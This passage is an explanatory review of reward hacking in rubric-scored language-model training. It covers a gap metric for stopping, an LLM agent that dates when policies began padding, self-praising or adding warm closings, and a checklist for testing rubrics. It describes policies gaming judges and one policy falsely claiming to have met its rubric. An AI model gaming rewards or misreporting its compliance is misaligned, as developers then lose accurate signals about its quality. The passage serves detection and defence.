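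In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until mid-training and then levelled off or widened again, while under the strong judge it kept narrowing to the end.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because two quantities that both improve early in training will correlate even if they are barely related. Agreement on the stopping point is better evidence, but only in the weak-judge runs. In the strong-judge runs, the training reward also peaked near the end, so the gap added no information about when to stop.

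With larger policies and the weak judge, the gap was narrowest at the same step where the panel's score peaked for the 14-billion-parameter model (step 200), and slightly earlier for the 32-billion-parameter model (step 325 instead of 400). Across the three sizes, stopping where the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with between 0.45 and 1.81 for stopping at the training reward's peak. These losses are small, so the science run of Yang and colleagues, which lost 21.5 points, would be a harder and more useful test.

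A narrowing gap could be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel mark these answers at ten checkpoints in each weak-judge run. The answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, with no decline. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

Length was not the main reason the gap narrowed. Long answers full of predictable headings could narrow it by themselves, but answers grew more under the weak judge in both fields, and those were the runs where the gap stopped narrowing. The gap may still have widened late in the weak-judge runs because the policy's ordinary answers had become so much longer than the ones it wrote with the rubric.

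A narrowing gap means that the policy is learning what the rubric rewards, but it can reveal little about whether the rubric rewards the right things. If a rubric rewards padding, the answers written with it in view will contain padding, and the policy will narrow the gap by learning to pad. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap was still narrowing when the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model.

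### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to detect habits that spread through a policy's answers. It is a language model with tools, and it reads a copy of the training log that contains the step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score. The researchers removed from this copy the clean score, the bonus and anything else that would reveal the feature they had rewarded.

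The agent has four groups of tools, which let it read answers from chosen steps, check for signs of known shortcuts, run its own Python analyses, and keep track of its hypotheses. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and then searches the steps where the count rises. If a hypothesis holds up, the agent issues an alert that gives a starting step and the evidence. Otherwise, it issues no alert.

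The researchers tested the agent by comparing the starting steps it gave with ones they had calculated from the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top answers, both averaged over five steps. Top answers were those with a total score of at least 0.99, and pattern-matching programs searched them for the feature. The ranges in the table below cover all twelve combinations of thresholds that the researchers tried. An answer with the 0.5 bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as a top answer, so the feature is more common in this group than among all answers.

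Five of the paper's authors then rated the feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four of the runs. The answers came from before, around and after the reference dates and were presented in random order. All five raters agreed on 85 answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90. This supports the claim that people can recognise the features consistently, but it doesn't confirm the dates, because the reported statistics measure agreement between raters, not how the ratings changed over time.

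The table compares the agent, which ran on the model Qwen3.5-plus, with Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code and with a simple monitor. The monitor used Qwen3.5-plus to read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Claude Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 | 332 |
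| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 | No alert |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 | No alert |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 | No alert |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 274 | 217 in three runs |

RHDA's dates fell within the range in four runs and were five or six steps early in the other two. Wang and colleagues take the comparison with Claude Code on the same model as evidence that their workflow matters, but most of RHDA's advantage comes from one run, the word bonus on instructions. Without it, the total errors would be 104 steps for RHDA and 94 for Claude Code, although RHDA would still be closer to the reference ranges. The simple monitor still missed the same three runs when given the scores.

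The test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms, because all six runs it used contained hacking. Wang and colleagues report no results for the two runs where hacking never began, or for policies trained on the clean score. The agent also read each log after the run had ended, so it could compare early answers with later ones in which the habit was obvious. A developer can't do this halfway through training, so the agent's accuracy in dating a past change doesn't show how quickly it would notice a new one.

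A method can accurately date when gaming began and still misidentify the shortcut. In the health run that rewarded a warm closing, RHDA wrongly described the shortcut as padding responses with comments about the answer itself. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet had a larger total dating error, 269 steps, but correctly described the shortcut as a conversational closing. A developer who wants to repair the reward needs the correct description more than the exact step.

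The agent cost about five cents per run, compared with about $1.50 for Claude Code with Claude Opus or Sonnet. When the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls, it was less accurate and often placed the start of hacking near the end of the training run. An early version that used a different model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the run with the word bonus. It chose step 631 as the start of hacking, but the reference was step 116.

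### A sequence of checks for a new rubric

The first five checks come before training and the rest during it.

1. Have the intended training judge mark a few hundred of the untrained policy's answers, and have experts mark some of them too. Count how many of the judge's credits are wrong, because overall agreement can look reassuring, as GPT-4o-mini's did in medicine.
2. Edit ordinary answers and see how the reward changes. Delete the most important advice from one copy and add an unexplained item to another. With the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the deletion hardly lowered the reward and the addition clearly raised it.
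3. Count how many of the policy's answers meet each criterion. GRPO can't teach one that no answer meets, and the policy may learn the easy ones first, as it did with disclaimers in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues.
4. Put the rubric in the untrained policy's prompt and compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones, without using the rubric to judge them. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 when it had the rubric, about twice what training achieved without it, so these answers may show where training leads. Nobody seems to have tested this as a forecast, and the instruction to stay truthful may make the answers better than the trained policy's.
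5. Ask another model for a bad answer that earns full marks, and repair the rubric if it succeeds. In *Rubric Armor*, such repairs made rubrics more likely to favour the better of two answers.
6. Every 20 to 25 steps, have a stronger judge mark the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and watch for a decline over several checkpoints. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score kept rising through the decline.
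7. Compare some of the same answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. Use judges from at least two companies, and people for a sample. This comparison reversed the panel's verdict on the strong-judge medical policy.
8. Read the highest-scoring answers from early, middle and late checkpoints, and count any phrase or structure that has become common. A search for typical phrases was enough to expose the science policy that claimed to have met its rubric.
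9. Choose a checkpoint from these measurements, then test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high.
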